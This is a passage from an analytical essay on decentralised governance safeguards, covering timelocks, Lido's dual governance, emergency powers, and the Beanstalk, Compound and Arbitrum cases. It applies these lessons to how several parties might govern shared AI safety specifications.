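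Requiring more approvers makes abuse harder, but it also makes new restrictions less likely to pass. If each approver had an independent 90 percent chance of signing a restriction, it would pass 73 percent of the time if it needed three approvers and 35 percent of the time if it needed ten. Negotiations would also take longer, which Aarne and Petrie see as a serious problem because AI technology changes so quickly.

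Expiry makes extortion possible. Without the extension rule, a single approver could refuse to sign anything as the deadline approached and demand concessions for keeping everyone's chips running. An approver that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips would be especially dangerous, since it could disable everyone else's and carry on alone. Majority extension stops a single approver from doing this, but a coalition still can. With three approvers, an extension needs two signatures, so any two can threaten to withhold it and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, nobody could extort anything this way, but a single approver could then prolong, possibly in secret, rules that all of them had agreed to replace.

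Some people might want a coalition to have this leverage, because it could press the others for stricter safety rules or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. Aarne and Petrie go further and consider letting any approver halt the whole industry, because AI development could affect humanity's survival and should have the consent of all major parties. They think this would be most feasible if limited to chips for research and development. Chips that run finished AI systems could continue under a baseline ruleset, so a dispute between governments would not shut down critical services.

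The main alternative to unanimity is a supermajority, in which some states have more votes than others and a few large companies perhaps vote too. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 34 can block it and a state with 33 cannot. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at *n* − *k* votes, here 33, which is one too few.) A coalition could adopt rules that harm a state without a blocking share. For example, it could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state, because of a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie know of no mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, and they expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would in effect make each of them a required approver.

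They also give the opposing argument that the power to overrule a single state could prevent one country from becoming too dominant, and that governments might accept this power if they did not know which of them it would eventually restrain. But the country with the most advanced AI industry could probably guess that it would be the one restrained, and its participation would matter most.

Smaller states might join more readily if they shared a seat as a collective approver, but they would need their own voting rule. If ten states shared a seat and decided by majority, five of them could keep the group from signing and so block a change that every other approver supported.

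A baseline ruleset would soften the effect of losing a vote, because a state could reject the new rules and still use its chips for most ordinary purposes. But it could not use them for frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that any major state would accept that limit indefinitely.

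## Delay and the right to leave

A signing threshold protects people whose votes can block a change. Outvoted members, and users who never had a vote, need time to react before the change applies. A timelock gives them that time by recording the approved function calls and the earliest time anyone may trigger them. During the wait, the old rules stay in force, the queued change is open to inspection, and anyone with the power to cancel it can do so.

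Pahari and colleagues say this wait protects a service's users from the DAO that governs it. In their survey, nine of the DAOs that vote on the chain have no such delay, and the others wait one to three days.

A delay before a change takes effect can give people time to detect a fault or trick in it, cancel it, or leave if they reject it. At Aave, a lending service, nine proposals have been cancelled after certification. Cancellation can be useful even when a proposal is not malicious, since markets can move between the vote and the execution.

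To detect a problem, people reading the code must know that the queued program is the one they inspected. In *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications*, Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber (2026) propose a system for organizations that share a contract but don't trust one another. Each organization builds the new version from its source code and runs its own private tests before voting. The contract's address is computed from a fingerprint of its code, so altered code would have a different address. An organization that loses the vote can withdraw its funds during the timelock.

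The delay before a change takes effect must be longer than the time it takes to notice the change, recognize the harm and act. No delay is long enough if nobody is looking, as happened at Synthetify. Someone who reads the queue of pending changes but can neither cancel a change nor leave can only warn others.

Leaving can also take longer than the delay before an amendment takes effect. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported $18.5 billion in deposits at Compound, of which borrowers had taken $7.5 billion. If every depositor had tried to leave during the two-day timelock, the money on hand would have covered about 60 percent of deposits, and depositors would have had to wait for borrowers to repay the rest.

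### Nine days to repair Compound

In September 2021, Compound's members voted on Proposal 62, which changed how the service rewards lenders and borrowers with COMP tokens. It passed by 729,781 votes to none. When it took effect on 29 September, a bug let users in some markets claim far more COMP than they had earned. Compound's usual seven-day procedure had not caught the bug.

The faulty contract held 280,000 COMP, according to Tally, worth $80 million according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Compound Labs, which first wrote the software, had handed control to the token holders. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* points out that the timelock, meant to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through, also delayed any repair.

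Within hours, a member called Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have suspended all COMP rewards. The losses grew while the proposal went through the procedure. On 3 October someone called a function that moved 202,472.5 COMP, a backlog of about two months, from a reserve into the faulty contract. Robert Leshner, in messages that The Cryptonomist reproduces, said developers had hoped a repair would take effect before anybody called the function. Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again* valued the tokens at $68 million and reported that four users soon took $21.5 million. The transfer brought the total put at risk to about 490,000 COMP.

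Proposal 63 won its vote, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without this side effect. It took effect on 8 October according to Compound Digest, or 9 October according to Blockworks.

By 14 October users had returned 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 remained unclaimed, and about 200,000 were still missing. The missing tokens were worth about $60 million at the price Blockworks gives, roughly $300 each. Tally's figure of up to $140 million covers all the exposed tokens.

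The delay caused only part of the loss, since the first 280,000 COMP were exposed as soon as Proposal 62 took effect. The clearest harm from the delay was the exposure of the second batch, about 41 percent of the total at risk, which a repair within four days would have protected. But the procedure also left time to withdraw a repair that would itself have done damage. *Legitimate Overrides*, an analysis of 705 incidents, found that groups of key holders contained an incident in a median of about 30 minutes, while on-chain votes took days. A project that wants that speed has to let a few people bypass the delay.

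### Taking one's share

Programmers use the term "rage quit" for members leaving in protest and taking their money with them. A DAO with a shared treasury could let anyone who rejects an approved change exchange their tokens for a proportional share of the treasury before the change takes effect.

Such a right would reduce what an attacker can gain. The attacker in the earlier example profited by $1.31 million from taking a treasury of $6 million. If holders of 22 percent of all tokens had left with their share, the treasury would have shrunk by $1.32 million and the attacker would have lost money despite succeeding. But holders of only 5 percent of tokens usually voted in that DAO. Unless many more holders paid attention to the exit window than to votes, the attacker would still profit at the expense of those who stayed.

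### Lido's dual governance

The right to leave is harder to provide where leaving is slow, as it is at Lido. Ethereum pays people who deposit ether, its currency, and run the computers that confirm transactions. Lido collects ether from users, passes it to operators who do this work, and gives users tradable receipts called stETH. Lido held 8.81 million ether at the end of 2025, according to CryptoPotato's *Lido Posts 23% Revenue Drop in 2025, Plans LDO Buyback* (2026).

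Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software, while stETH holders bear the risk. In June 2025 a proposal passed with 53.6 million LDO in favour, 5.35 percent of the supply. At the March 2026 price of 27 cents, those tokens would be worth about $14.5 million, a small sum compared with the deposits they govern. Buying that many would push up the price, and other LDO holders could vote against the buyer, but stETH holders would have no vote.

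An ordinary timelock would not protect Lido's stakers well, because all withdrawals from Ethereum's deposit system go through one queue of limited capacity, and a large withdrawal can take weeks or months. The Lido proposal that passed in June 2025 introduced a delay that grows with the opposition. Lido's overview, *Dual Governance*, dates the scheme's launch to 4 July 2025.

An unopposed proposal waits three days. The contract then clears it for execution, and it can take effect a day later. To object, stETH holders lock their tokens in a contract that LDO holders cannot change. Once they have locked 1 percent of all stETH, LDO holders can no longer execute proposals. If the share locked is *R* percent, for values from 1 to 10, the block lasts

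5 + 40 × (*R* − 1) / 9 days.

In the version described in *Dual Governance mechanism design* (sam, pshe and colleagues, 2024), the count starts when the objectors reach 1 percent or when LDO holders submit their latest proposal, whichever is later. An attacker therefore cannot slip in a second proposal just before the block ends. A notice period of up to three days follows, in which more holders can lock tokens and prolong the block.

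With 8.81 million stETH in existence, the delays would be as follows:

| Share locked | stETH locked | Block | Block plus notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88,100 | 5 days | 8 days |
| 4% | 352,400 | 18.3 days | 21.3 days |
| 7% | 616,700 | 31.7 days | 34.7 days |
| 10% | 881,000 | 45 days | 48 days |

During the block, LDO holders can cancel all pending proposals, and the objectors can take back their tokens after at least five hours. If neither side gives way and the objectors hold 10 percent or less, LDO holders get five hours to carry out the pending proposals regardless of opposition. This keeps a holder of 1 percent from freezing Lido indefinitely.

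If more than 10 percent of stETH is still locked after 45 days, a rage quit begins. The contract sends all the locked tokens for withdrawal, and nobody can execute a proposal until the withdrawals are complete and another seven days have passed.

Suppose LDO holders submit a proposal that would let them seize deposits. On day 2, objectors lock 1 percent of stETH, and over the following weeks the share rises to 11 percent, or 969,100 stETH. The rage quit starts on day 47. If the withdrawals take 30 days, the block ends on day 84. LDO holders can then go ahead with the proposal, but they can no longer seize the objectors' ether.

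Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* gives a further lock of 60 to 180 days before the objectors get their funds back, so in the example they would have to wait until at least day 144. The lock starts at 60 days and grows by 15 with each consecutive rage quit, to deter anyone from paralysing the project by leaving repeatedly, but it applies to honest objectors too.

The threat of leaving also puts some pressure on LDO holders. Lido earned $37.4 million in staking fees in 2025, so losing a tenth of deposits would cost it roughly $3.7 million a year. That loss might settle a dispute over fees, but it would hardly deter someone who expected to steal from the remaining depositors.

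### Who reacts in time?

Two teams tested the scheme before its launch, and Lido's *Dual Governance* note on parameter values summarizes their work. CollectifDAO, which had a grant from Lido, simulated holders who react at different speeds and concluded that the 1 and 10 percent thresholds suited how stETH was distributed. 20squares analysed the incentives with game theory and found that the mechanism works mostly as intended against plainly malicious proposals, but was not certain that the mechanism would work when a proposal's consequences are unclear. It also warned that people could repeatedly trigger and release the block to delay decisions. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly people learn of a proposal, for which there was little data.

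Much stETH is held in places such as exchanges and other contracts, and its owners can't move it quickly. Holders who notice a bad proposal early may prefer to withdraw on their own, which makes them safer but leaves fewer tokens to reach the 1 percent that would protect the others. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* describes a partial remedy, in which a holder who has requested a withdrawal receives a claim on the ether and can lock that claim as an objection while waiting in the queue. But if a rage quit follows, the extra lock of at least 60 days applies to the ether, so a holder who is already leaving has a reason not to lock the claim.

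Tying execution to withdrawals also created a new risk of deadlock. If a bug stopped withdrawals during a rage quit, LDO holders could not execute the repair until withdrawals finished, and withdrawals could not finish without the repair. Lido's *LIP-28*, the text of the vote that approved the final design in May 2025, therefore provides for a tiebreaker committee of three outside groups, any two of which can together execute the blocked proposal.

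The stETH holders' right to leave depends on the code and also on the members of a different committee, which has a temporary power to switch dual governance off. Four of its seven members can declare an emergency, and five can then return control to the LDO vote. Three of the seven belong to Lido's own teams, so an attacker who corrupted those three would need two more. The power was due to expire in June 2026, but a proposal in Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* discussion called for a one-year extension, partly because AI tools were helping researchers find weaknesses in software that had passed its audits.

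### Harm that follows people who leave

Lido's objectors are safe once they have withdrawn their ether, because no later change to Lido can affect it. The argument for exit works only when a bad rule harms people through something they have put into the agreement and can take out again.

A weaker AI safety rule could also harm people outside the agreement. If the parties vote to relax the risk limit for the proposed DNA machine, a state that leaves in protest is as exposed to an escaped pathogen as the states that stay. People in countries that never joined are exposed too, and their governments have no membership to withdraw.

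Leaving could even increase the danger. At Lido, the disputed proposal can go ahead once the objectors have left. In a safety agreement, the parties most worried about a change would be the first to leave, and they could then no longer vote against the next weakening. A departing state might also stop obeying the restrictions that remain.

The right to leave could give members some protection, because a majority might drop a proposal rather than lose a member. This is plausible if the member is a large AI developer whose restraint the others want, or a supplier of chips that they need. But a party's influence would then depend on how much the others would lose if it left, which may be unrelated to how much the proposal would harm it. A small country without an AI industry would have very little influence of this kind, and those outside the agreement would have none.

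Detection does not have this weakness, because people outside an agreement can read a proposed change to it. If the parties published a new specification and its world model before the change took effect, independent researchers could check whether the new rules allowed dangerous behaviour that the old ones had forbidden. Some details would have to stay secret, such as a list of DNA sequences that the machine must refuse. Trusted reviewers could examine those, but the public would have to rely on their judgement.

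Cancellation also still works, as long as someone acts for the people at risk. If only the parties can cancel, an outsider who finds a serious flaw has to persuade one of them. A milder option would be to use Lido's growing delay without the exit. The agreement could let public health agencies, for instance, extend the delay up to a fixed limit but not block the change permanently. Lido discourages frivolous objections by making objectors lock up their own money. An agency would have no comparable stake, so the agreement might have to limit how often it could object.

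People who cannot leave could also use the wait to prepare. For example, laboratories could develop tests for the pathogens that the new rule makes more likely, but this would take months or years, and most timelocks last only a few days.

A long delay would be dangerous if the existing rule had a flaw, as Compound's did. The parties could reduce this danger by applying new restrictions at once and delaying only weakenings. But even a pure restriction can do damage. Compound's Proposal 63 would have cut off services that depended on the payments. Many repairs would also be hard to classify. A better test for dangerous DNA might catch more pathogens but allow a few harmless sequences that the old test blocked. Because it permits something new, it would count as a weakening and have to wait. To avoid this, the parties could add the new test immediately, keep the old one running beside it, and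 remove the old one only after the full delay.

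## Emergency paths that bypass the safeguards

Compound needed nine days to repair a bug that users could exploit in the meantime. Many projects keep an emergency path that skips some normal safeguards so they can change or stop the system faster in such cases. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, checked the timing of 52 emergency interventions. Councils with delegated powers took a median of 60 to 90 minutes to contain an incident, far less time than a vote. If a theft drains $50,000 a minute, the loss would be $4.5 million if a council stopped it after 90 minutes and $216 million if stopping it took a three-day vote.

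Elem and Talmon give the expected cost of an emergency mechanism as

standing cost + Σ P(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

where P(h) is the probability of an incident of type *h*, T the time the mechanism takes to contain it, D(h) the damage per unit of time, and B the disruption to everyone else. The standing cost is the trust that a project loses by having the mechanism at all. They estimate it partly from the tone of forum posts, so an emergency path looks cheaper if the community likes it, whether or not it is secure. The formula has no separate term for the chance that an attacker uses the path.

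An attacker who can make the same change through the ordinary amendment procedure or an emergency function will use whichever is easier. A week of voting followed by a timelock therefore adds no protection if the emergency function can make that change within a day and on easier terms.

### The Beanstalk attack

Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum, issued a token named Bean that was meant to trade at one dollar. Users who deposited Beans or certain other tokens in its store, the Silo, received votes. A successful proposal could run any code on Beanstalk's contract, including code that moved the deposits.

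According to Beanstalk's published town hall record, an attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans on 16 April 2022, enough to meet the 0.1 percent of votes required to make a proposal. The attacker then submitted two proposals. Number 18 would transfer the project's assets to the attacker, and number 19 would send $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official donation address. The developers noticed both proposals but thought that both were for the donation.

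The rest of the attack depended on a flash loan, in which a lender lends money without collateral and the borrower repays it within the same transaction. Ethereum carries out a transaction completely or not at all, so if the repayment fails, the lender still has the money. Anyone can therefore borrow very large sums for a few seconds. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) gives Aave's fee as 0.09 percent, or $900,000 on a billion dollars.

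Beanstalk's emergency function could execute a proposal 24 hours after its submission. A little over 24 hours later, at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, the attacker sent a single transaction. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. It borrowed $1 billion in three dollar-backed tokens from Aave, and about $44 million in Beans and another dollar token from two exchanges.
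2. It placed the money in pools at Curve, a trading service, and received pool tokens that the Silo accepted as deposits.
3. It deposited the pool tokens, which gave the attacker more than two thirds of all votes.
4. It called the emergency function, which ran the code of proposal 18 and sent the Silo's assets to the attacker.
5. It exchanged enough of these assets to repay the lenders, and the attacker kept the rest.

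The founders put the attacker's share of the votes at 67 percent. Stephens, who heads the smart contract auditing firm Veridise, puts it at about 79 percent in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*.

Beanstalk Farms' statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), puts the loss at about $77 million in assets other than Beans. Many reports, such as Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022), put it at $182 million. The founders explained that the larger total included Beans, which were worth a dollar each before the attack. Their price fell by 90 percent straight afterwards, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, so nobody could have sold them for anything near their earlier value. The founders' explanation is more convincing than that of Stephens, who attributes the difference to loan repayments, fees and trading losses,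 because repaying a loan only returns the lender's money and the fees were around a million dollars.

### Which condition failed?

Beanstalk also had a normal function for executing proposals. The two had these conditions:

| | Normal function | Emergency function |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest use | After voting closes | 24 hours after the proposal, with voting still open |
| Votes needed | A majority | Two thirds |
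| Votes counted | As they stood when voting closed | As they stand when someone calls the function |
| Time between the last vote and execution | At least one later transaction | None |

The emergency function was more vulnerable to flash loans than the normal function, even though it needed more votes. Under the normal function, an attacker could not have used a flash loan to supply the votes, because the loan would have had to be repaid before execution. The 24-hour wait did not prevent the attack, because it began when the attacker submitted the proposal and ended before the attacker borrowed anything.

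A higher threshold would probably not have stopped the attack either. If Stephens's figure is right, the attacker would have passed a threshold of 75 percent, and could perhaps have borrowed more. A longer wait after submission would have given people more time to read the code, but the attacker could still have taken the loan when the wait ended.

Counting votes from holdings at the time of the proposal would have stopped the attack by itself. The attacker would have had only the votes from the 212,000 Beans, and none from the billion dollars. Stephens recommends this kind of snapshot. The Paypers reports that the project leads also blamed the vote count, which they admitted was not "flash loan resistant".

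Starting the 24 hours at approval would have worked only if the contract had counted the votes again at the end of the wait, when the borrowed ones would have been gone, or if someone had stopped the proposal by hand. Without a second count, the proposal would have stayed approved. The founders could have stopped it with their owner key, which could pause the contract. They used the key on 17 April to pause Beanstalk and remove the voting system, but the assets were already gone.

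A snapshot does not stop someone who holds two thirds of the votes before making the proposal. At Beanstalk, such an attacker would have had to put tens of millions of dollars or more at risk for at least a day, instead of paying about a million to borrow the funds for one transaction.

### Warnings and an audit

*The Decentralized Financial Crisis* described in February 2020 how an attacker could use a flash loan to take over the governance of the lending service Maker. The attacker would borrow ether, exchange it for 50,000 of Maker's governance tokens, vote in a malicious governance contract, and repay the loan with ether taken from Maker. At the time, flash-loan lenders did not have enough money available for this. Beanstalk launched after the paper appeared, but Stephens writes that flash-loan takeovers of governance were still largely undocumented at that point.

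Beanstalk's users also raised the danger. The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* quotes a user, Mr Mochi, who wrote on 12 February 2022 that the rules did not account for flash-loan governance attacks. He asked whether an emergency committee could block them. The founders' account replied that manipulation was no concern until votes could be traded. But an attacker did not need to buy votes, because depositing borrowed tokens created new votes. On 12 April, five days before the theft, another user asked why flash loans were not a threat. A founder answered by explaining the protections against price manipulation.

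In the week before the attack, the amount of money in the pools and the share of Beans held there both rose sharply. The founders said this made it possible to acquire 67 percent of the votes. The emergency function had become much easier to abuse, even though its code had not changed.

This may also explain part of a dispute over the audit. The security firm Omniscia finished auditing Beanstalk on 2 April 2022 and reported 76 findings, according to Beanstalk Farms (2022). After the theft, Omniscia said that the exploited code differed from the code it had audited. The founders replied that the audit covered everything up to the seventh proposal, including the emergency function, which had been there since launch. By their account, Omniscia pointed to the deposit tokens that later proposals had added, which the attacker used. Both could be right if those later proposals created the easiest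 way to use the function with borrowed votes. Omniscia's position is still weaker than it sounds, because Rekt's *Beanstalk* notes that Omniscia's report did comment on the governance contract.

### Five signatures instead of a vote

Beanstalk replaced on-chain execution with a multisignature wallet. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) describes a wallet that initially required five of seven signatures and was to require five of nine before the project reopened. Token holders vote off-chain, with votes counted from holdings at the time of the proposal, and the signatories carry out the result. Beanstalk kept a safer version of the fast route, in which the signatories can execute a proposal after 24 hours if it has more than two thirds of the votes but must ignore any result obtained with a flash loan.

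In an emergency, the signatories can also pause Beanstalk or install a small repair without a vote, but they must then publish a report on it. This arrangement closes the route that the attacker used, but it lets any five signatories acting together rewrite the contract. The plan limits the developers of Beanstalk Farms to four of the nine keys, so they can neither force a change nor block one by themselves.

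The signatories are anonymous, even to one another, to make them harder to bribe or threaten. The founders choose them, and only the founders and their lawyer know the names. According to the plan, this makes the founders the main target, because signatories who wanted to steal could first silence the people able to identify them. The founders therefore record a fingerprint of the list of names on the blockchain and leave the list with the lawyer, who can publish it if they cannot.

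### Stopping, delaying and rewriting

Emergency powers differ in how much damage their holders can do. A power to stop suspends some activity, such as withdrawals, under the existing rules. Someone who abuses it can lock people out of their money but can't take it. A power to delay postpones a proposed change, so someone who abuses it can keep the old rules in force for longer. A power to rewrite, such as Beanstalk's emergency function, changes the rules or people's balances. Someone who abuses it can do anything that an ordinary amendment could do, including take people's money.

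A power to delay might have been enough to save Beanstalk. The founders thought the two proposals were odd, and these were the first the development team had not known about in advance. The founders were not suspicious enough to shut the system down, but they might well have asked for two more days and an explanation.

Designers can also limit what an emergency power can stop. Curve's emergency committee can halt the issue of new tokens but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. In Elem and Talmon's sample, interventions limited to particular accounts or functions contained incidents about as well as those that stopped a whole service or network, though the sample is small.

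### Pauses that expire

A power that seems limited can become much more dangerous when its holder also controls a few members of the body meant to correct its misuse. L2BEAT, which assesses the security of blockchain networks, analyses this problem in its *Stages update*, using the example of OP Mainnet. This network processes transactions cheaply and reports the results to Ethereum, where a bridge holds users' deposits and releases them according to the reports. Normally anyone can challenge a false report. After a bug in the challenge system, the OP Foundation could switch to a fallback in which only the foundation could submit and challenge reports. A Security Council could reverse a false report within seven days if ten of its 13 members signed.

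L2BEAT describes how a dishonest foundation could turn this safety measure into theft:

1. The foundation switches to the fallback.
2. It bribes four council members to do nothing, which leaves only nine to sign.
3. It submits a report that assigns everyone's deposits to itself.
4. After seven days without a reversal, it withdraws all the money in the bridge.

The four bribed members are the blocking minority, and here their refusal to sign lets the change through. A higher threshold would make matters worse, because if all 13 had to sign, bribing one member would be enough.

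An attack that uses an ordinary pause causes a permanent freeze rather than theft. Suppose a small group can pause the network and only the council can restart it. If the group pauses it and bribes four council members to block a restart, nobody can withdraw. L2BEAT proposes that each pause expire automatically and that a cooldown follow before the group can pause again. If a pause lasts *p* days and the cooldown *c* days, repeated pauses can freeze the network for at most a fraction *p* / (*p* + *c*) of the time over the long run, which is a quarter for a 7-day pause and a 21-day cooldown. The cooldown also has to be long enough for people to withdraw their money. This remedy does not prevent theft, so L2BEAT also wants the challenge system to stay open to people outside the foundation.

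A time limit can apply to the power to pause as well as to each pause. Balancer, a trading service, gave its pools a power to pause that lapsed after a fixed period, so that they would eventually run without interference. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, Balancer's team could no longer pause the older pools, and the exploit succeeded there. The team contained the loss by pausing newer pools, where the power was still in force. Elem and Talmon suggest that such powers should end only after the code has passed specified security tests, rather than on a fixed date. They also want emergency councils to need regular reauthorization, which would deal with councils that keep justifying their own continuation.

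### Emergency powers in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, an attacker stole about $220 million from Cetus, which operates on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses. Cetus then asked for a vote on changing Sui's software to recover the money. Elem and Talmon report that 90.9 percent of the stake voted in favour, while the Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The recovered money went to a multisignature wallet shared by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm, and distributing it required four of six signatures.

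The freeze was quick and affected only two addresses. It kept the thief from moving the money, which left time for a vote on the more drastic step. The objection is that the validators acted before anyone had voted, and could freeze the address of a dissident or a business rival in the same way. The vote does not fully answer this objection, because people with more stake had more say over someone else's account. According to a scan by the exchange Bybit, which Elem and Talmon cite, 16 of 166 blockchains had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them fairly easily.

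Arbitrum, another network that reports to Ethereum, used a much broader power in April 2026. Thieves had taken $292 million from the project Kelp DAO, and about $71.1 million of it was at an address on Arbitrum, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's Security Council moved this money to an address from which only a further governance decision can release it. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send transactions in another address's name, used it to transfer the stolen ether, and restored the original contract, all in one step.

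Supporters on Arbitrum's forum argued that waiting for a vote would have meant losing the money. A public vote would have warned the thief. The council also acted on law enforcement's information about the thief's identity, as The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports, and it left other users' accounts alone. Critics on the forum replied that nine of the council's 12 members can act in anyone's name, and that there are no published criteria for when they may. One commenter praised the council's authority as narrow, but only this use of it was narrow. Arbitrum called the action a freeze, but the council had to rewrite the rules to carry it out, and nothing in the code would have stopped it from sending the money elsewhere.

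StakeWise, a staking service, recovered $20.7 million after the Balancer theft. A seven-member emergency group, with only one member from the core team, destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address that the DAO controlled. No other users were affected. But the same power could have erased anyone's balance, and the team later started a vote to give it up. Giving it up would protect users from the group but leave them without that remedy in the next theft. A power only to freeze addresses might not have worked as well. The blockchain Sonic froze suspected addresses after the same exploit, but the attacker could approve transfers by signature from another address, and 78.5 percent of the funds were lost.

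### Emergency changes to an AI specification

An AI specification shared by several parties would also need a fast route for emergencies, and the blockchain cases suggest allowing that route only to add restrictions. In the DNA machine example, two of nine approvers might be able to stop production within an hour, while permission to make a new class of sequences would still need the full number of signatures and the normal delay. Someone who captured the fast route could then use it to shut the machine down, but not to make it produce a pathogen.

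An expiring pause is harder to arrange for the DNA machine than for a blockchain, because the end of a pause restores people's access to their money on OP Mainnet but resumes a possible hazard at the machine. If the approvers had to agree on a repair before the deadline, a bribed blocking minority could refuse to sign and wait for the machine to restart unrepaired. The machine could instead restart with permission to make only a short list of sequences that all the parties had approved in advance, much like the baseline ruleset that Aarne and Petrie propose for chips. This would keep essential production going without rewarding the minority for its refusal.

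Some emergencies would call for a new permission. During an epidemic, for example, the specification might block a sequence that a vaccine needs. The parties could allow that one sequence, at one laboratory, in a fixed quantity. They would need to count only approvers who held their positions before the request. Otherwise, an attacker might add friendly approvers or borrow another party's signing rights just before the decision. Beanstalk needed a snapshot for the same reason. Any waiting period should start once the approvers have approved the exact text.

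A time limit would do little to make such a permission safe. Arbitrum could restore its old contract a moment after changing it, but a pathogen made during a one-hour exception, or an AI model trained while a limit on computing power was lifted, would still exist after the exception ended. An emergency permission should therefore need as many signatures as a non-emergency change that weakens the agreement, and the parties would have to save time by keeping approvers and technical reviewers on call.

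## Buying, borrowing and bribing votes

Beanstalk's attacker held a borrowed majority for a few seconds. People can also gather votes over days or months by buying tokens, borrowing them, or paying their holders to vote as instructed.

Token voting relies on voters who would lose money from a bad decision and will therefore oppose it. Buying, borrowing and bribing weaken that incentive to different degrees. Suppose someone needs a million votes in a DAO whose tokens trade at $10, and the change they want will halve the price:

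| Method | Cost of the votes | Who loses $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the tokens and keep them | $10 million, half of it recoverable | The buyer |
| Borrow the tokens for ten days at 10 percent a year | About $27,000 in interest | The lender |
| Pay holders 0.15 percent of their tokens' value | $15,000 | The holders who sold their votes |

A buyer can avoid the loss by selling before the price falls. A borrower can profit from the damage by selling the tokens once the votes are counted, then buying them back at half the price to return them.

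The holders in the last row accept a bad bargain as a group, but each has a reason to take the money. Someone with 1,000 tokens loses $5,000 if the change passes, but their one small vote will hardly affect whether it does, and selling it brings in $15.

### The Compound vote of July 2024

The group behind the July 2024 attack on Compound bought and borrowed votes. Pahari and colleagues traced them to 29 addresses, which together held 853 COMP before 29 March and 682,181 by late July. About 560,000 of these came through four exchanges, mostly KuCoin and Bybit, and the group's leader, an investor known as Humpy, borrowed another 118,089 from Compound itself.

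The group, called the Golden Boys, wanted Compound to put part of its treasury into a vault named goldCOMP. Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) presents the vault as a way for COMP holders to earn a return. Many members regarded it as an attempt to take the money, because the group's own multisignature controlled the vault. It took three proposals to get a majority:

| Proposed on | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
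|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The third proposal succeeded through vote sniping, which means holding votes back until opponents have no time to respond. Thirty-four minutes before voting closed, it had about 118,600 votes in favour, almost exactly as many as the previous proposal had when it lost. Then another 563,591 arrived, the last eight minutes before the close.

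Pahari and colleagues partly blame apathy and write that fewer people voted against each successive proposal. Their figures, however, show that opposition fell after May but rose again for the third vote. Apathy still mattered, since the May turnout would have defeated the third proposal by about 29,000 votes. But members also suspected that the group held only about 325,000 tokens, so the opposition looked large enough to defeat it.

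The 499,000 COMP were worth about $24 million. At the same price, the tokens the group had bought were worth about $27 million, so the attack made sense only if those tokens kept much of their value. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* mentions another possible motive. By some estimates, the treasury's COMP would have given Humpy enough votes to influence later decisions.

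At that time, only the proposer could cancel a proposal. Members drafted a proposal to hand the timelock to a multisignature wallet, but this would have let the wallet's signatories pass any change they liked, and it could not have stopped the proposal that had already won. They negotiated instead. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that on 29 July Compound's head of business development published a plan to pay 30 percent of current and future reserves to people who lock up COMP. In return, Humpy agreed to cancel the winning proposal, as The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reported the next day.

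OpenZeppelin, Compound's security contractor, says in *Strengthening DeFi* that the result safeguarded $24 million. The treasury did keep its tokens, and the payments would go proportionally to every holder who locked up COMP, so they would pass the fairness test that *SoK* applies to coalitions. But the group had used a sniped vote to extract a concession, and its large holding entitled it to a large share of the payments.

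In August, members voted 1,398,783 to none to give an existing community multisignature a veto, which lapses unless members renew it. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 2026 to February 2030. The extension avoids a gap in protection, but members must wait longer before they can remove a bad veto holder by declining to renew.

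### A bribe that costs nine dollars

Paying voters could be far cheaper than buying tokens. Suppose nine approvers decide by majority, and each would lose $1 million if a certain change passed. A briber offers each approver $1 for voting in favour, plus $1 million if the change would have failed without that vote.

If exactly four others vote in favour, an approver's vote decides the result. Voting in favour then costs the approver $1 million and earns $1,000,001. In every other case, a vote in favour doesn't change the result and earns $1. Voting in favour therefore leaves the approver $1 better off whatever the others do. If all nine approvers follow this reasoning, the change passes with four votes to spare, so no single vote is decisive, and the briber pays $9 in total for a change that costs the approvers $9 million.

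Ernesto Dal Bó analysed such offers in *Bribing Voters* (2007). In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described a similar "P + epsilon" attack on systems that pay voters a reward P for agreeing with the majority. The briber promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for a false answer and ends up in the minority. If everyone accepts, the false answer wins and the system pays the rewards, so the briber pays nothing.

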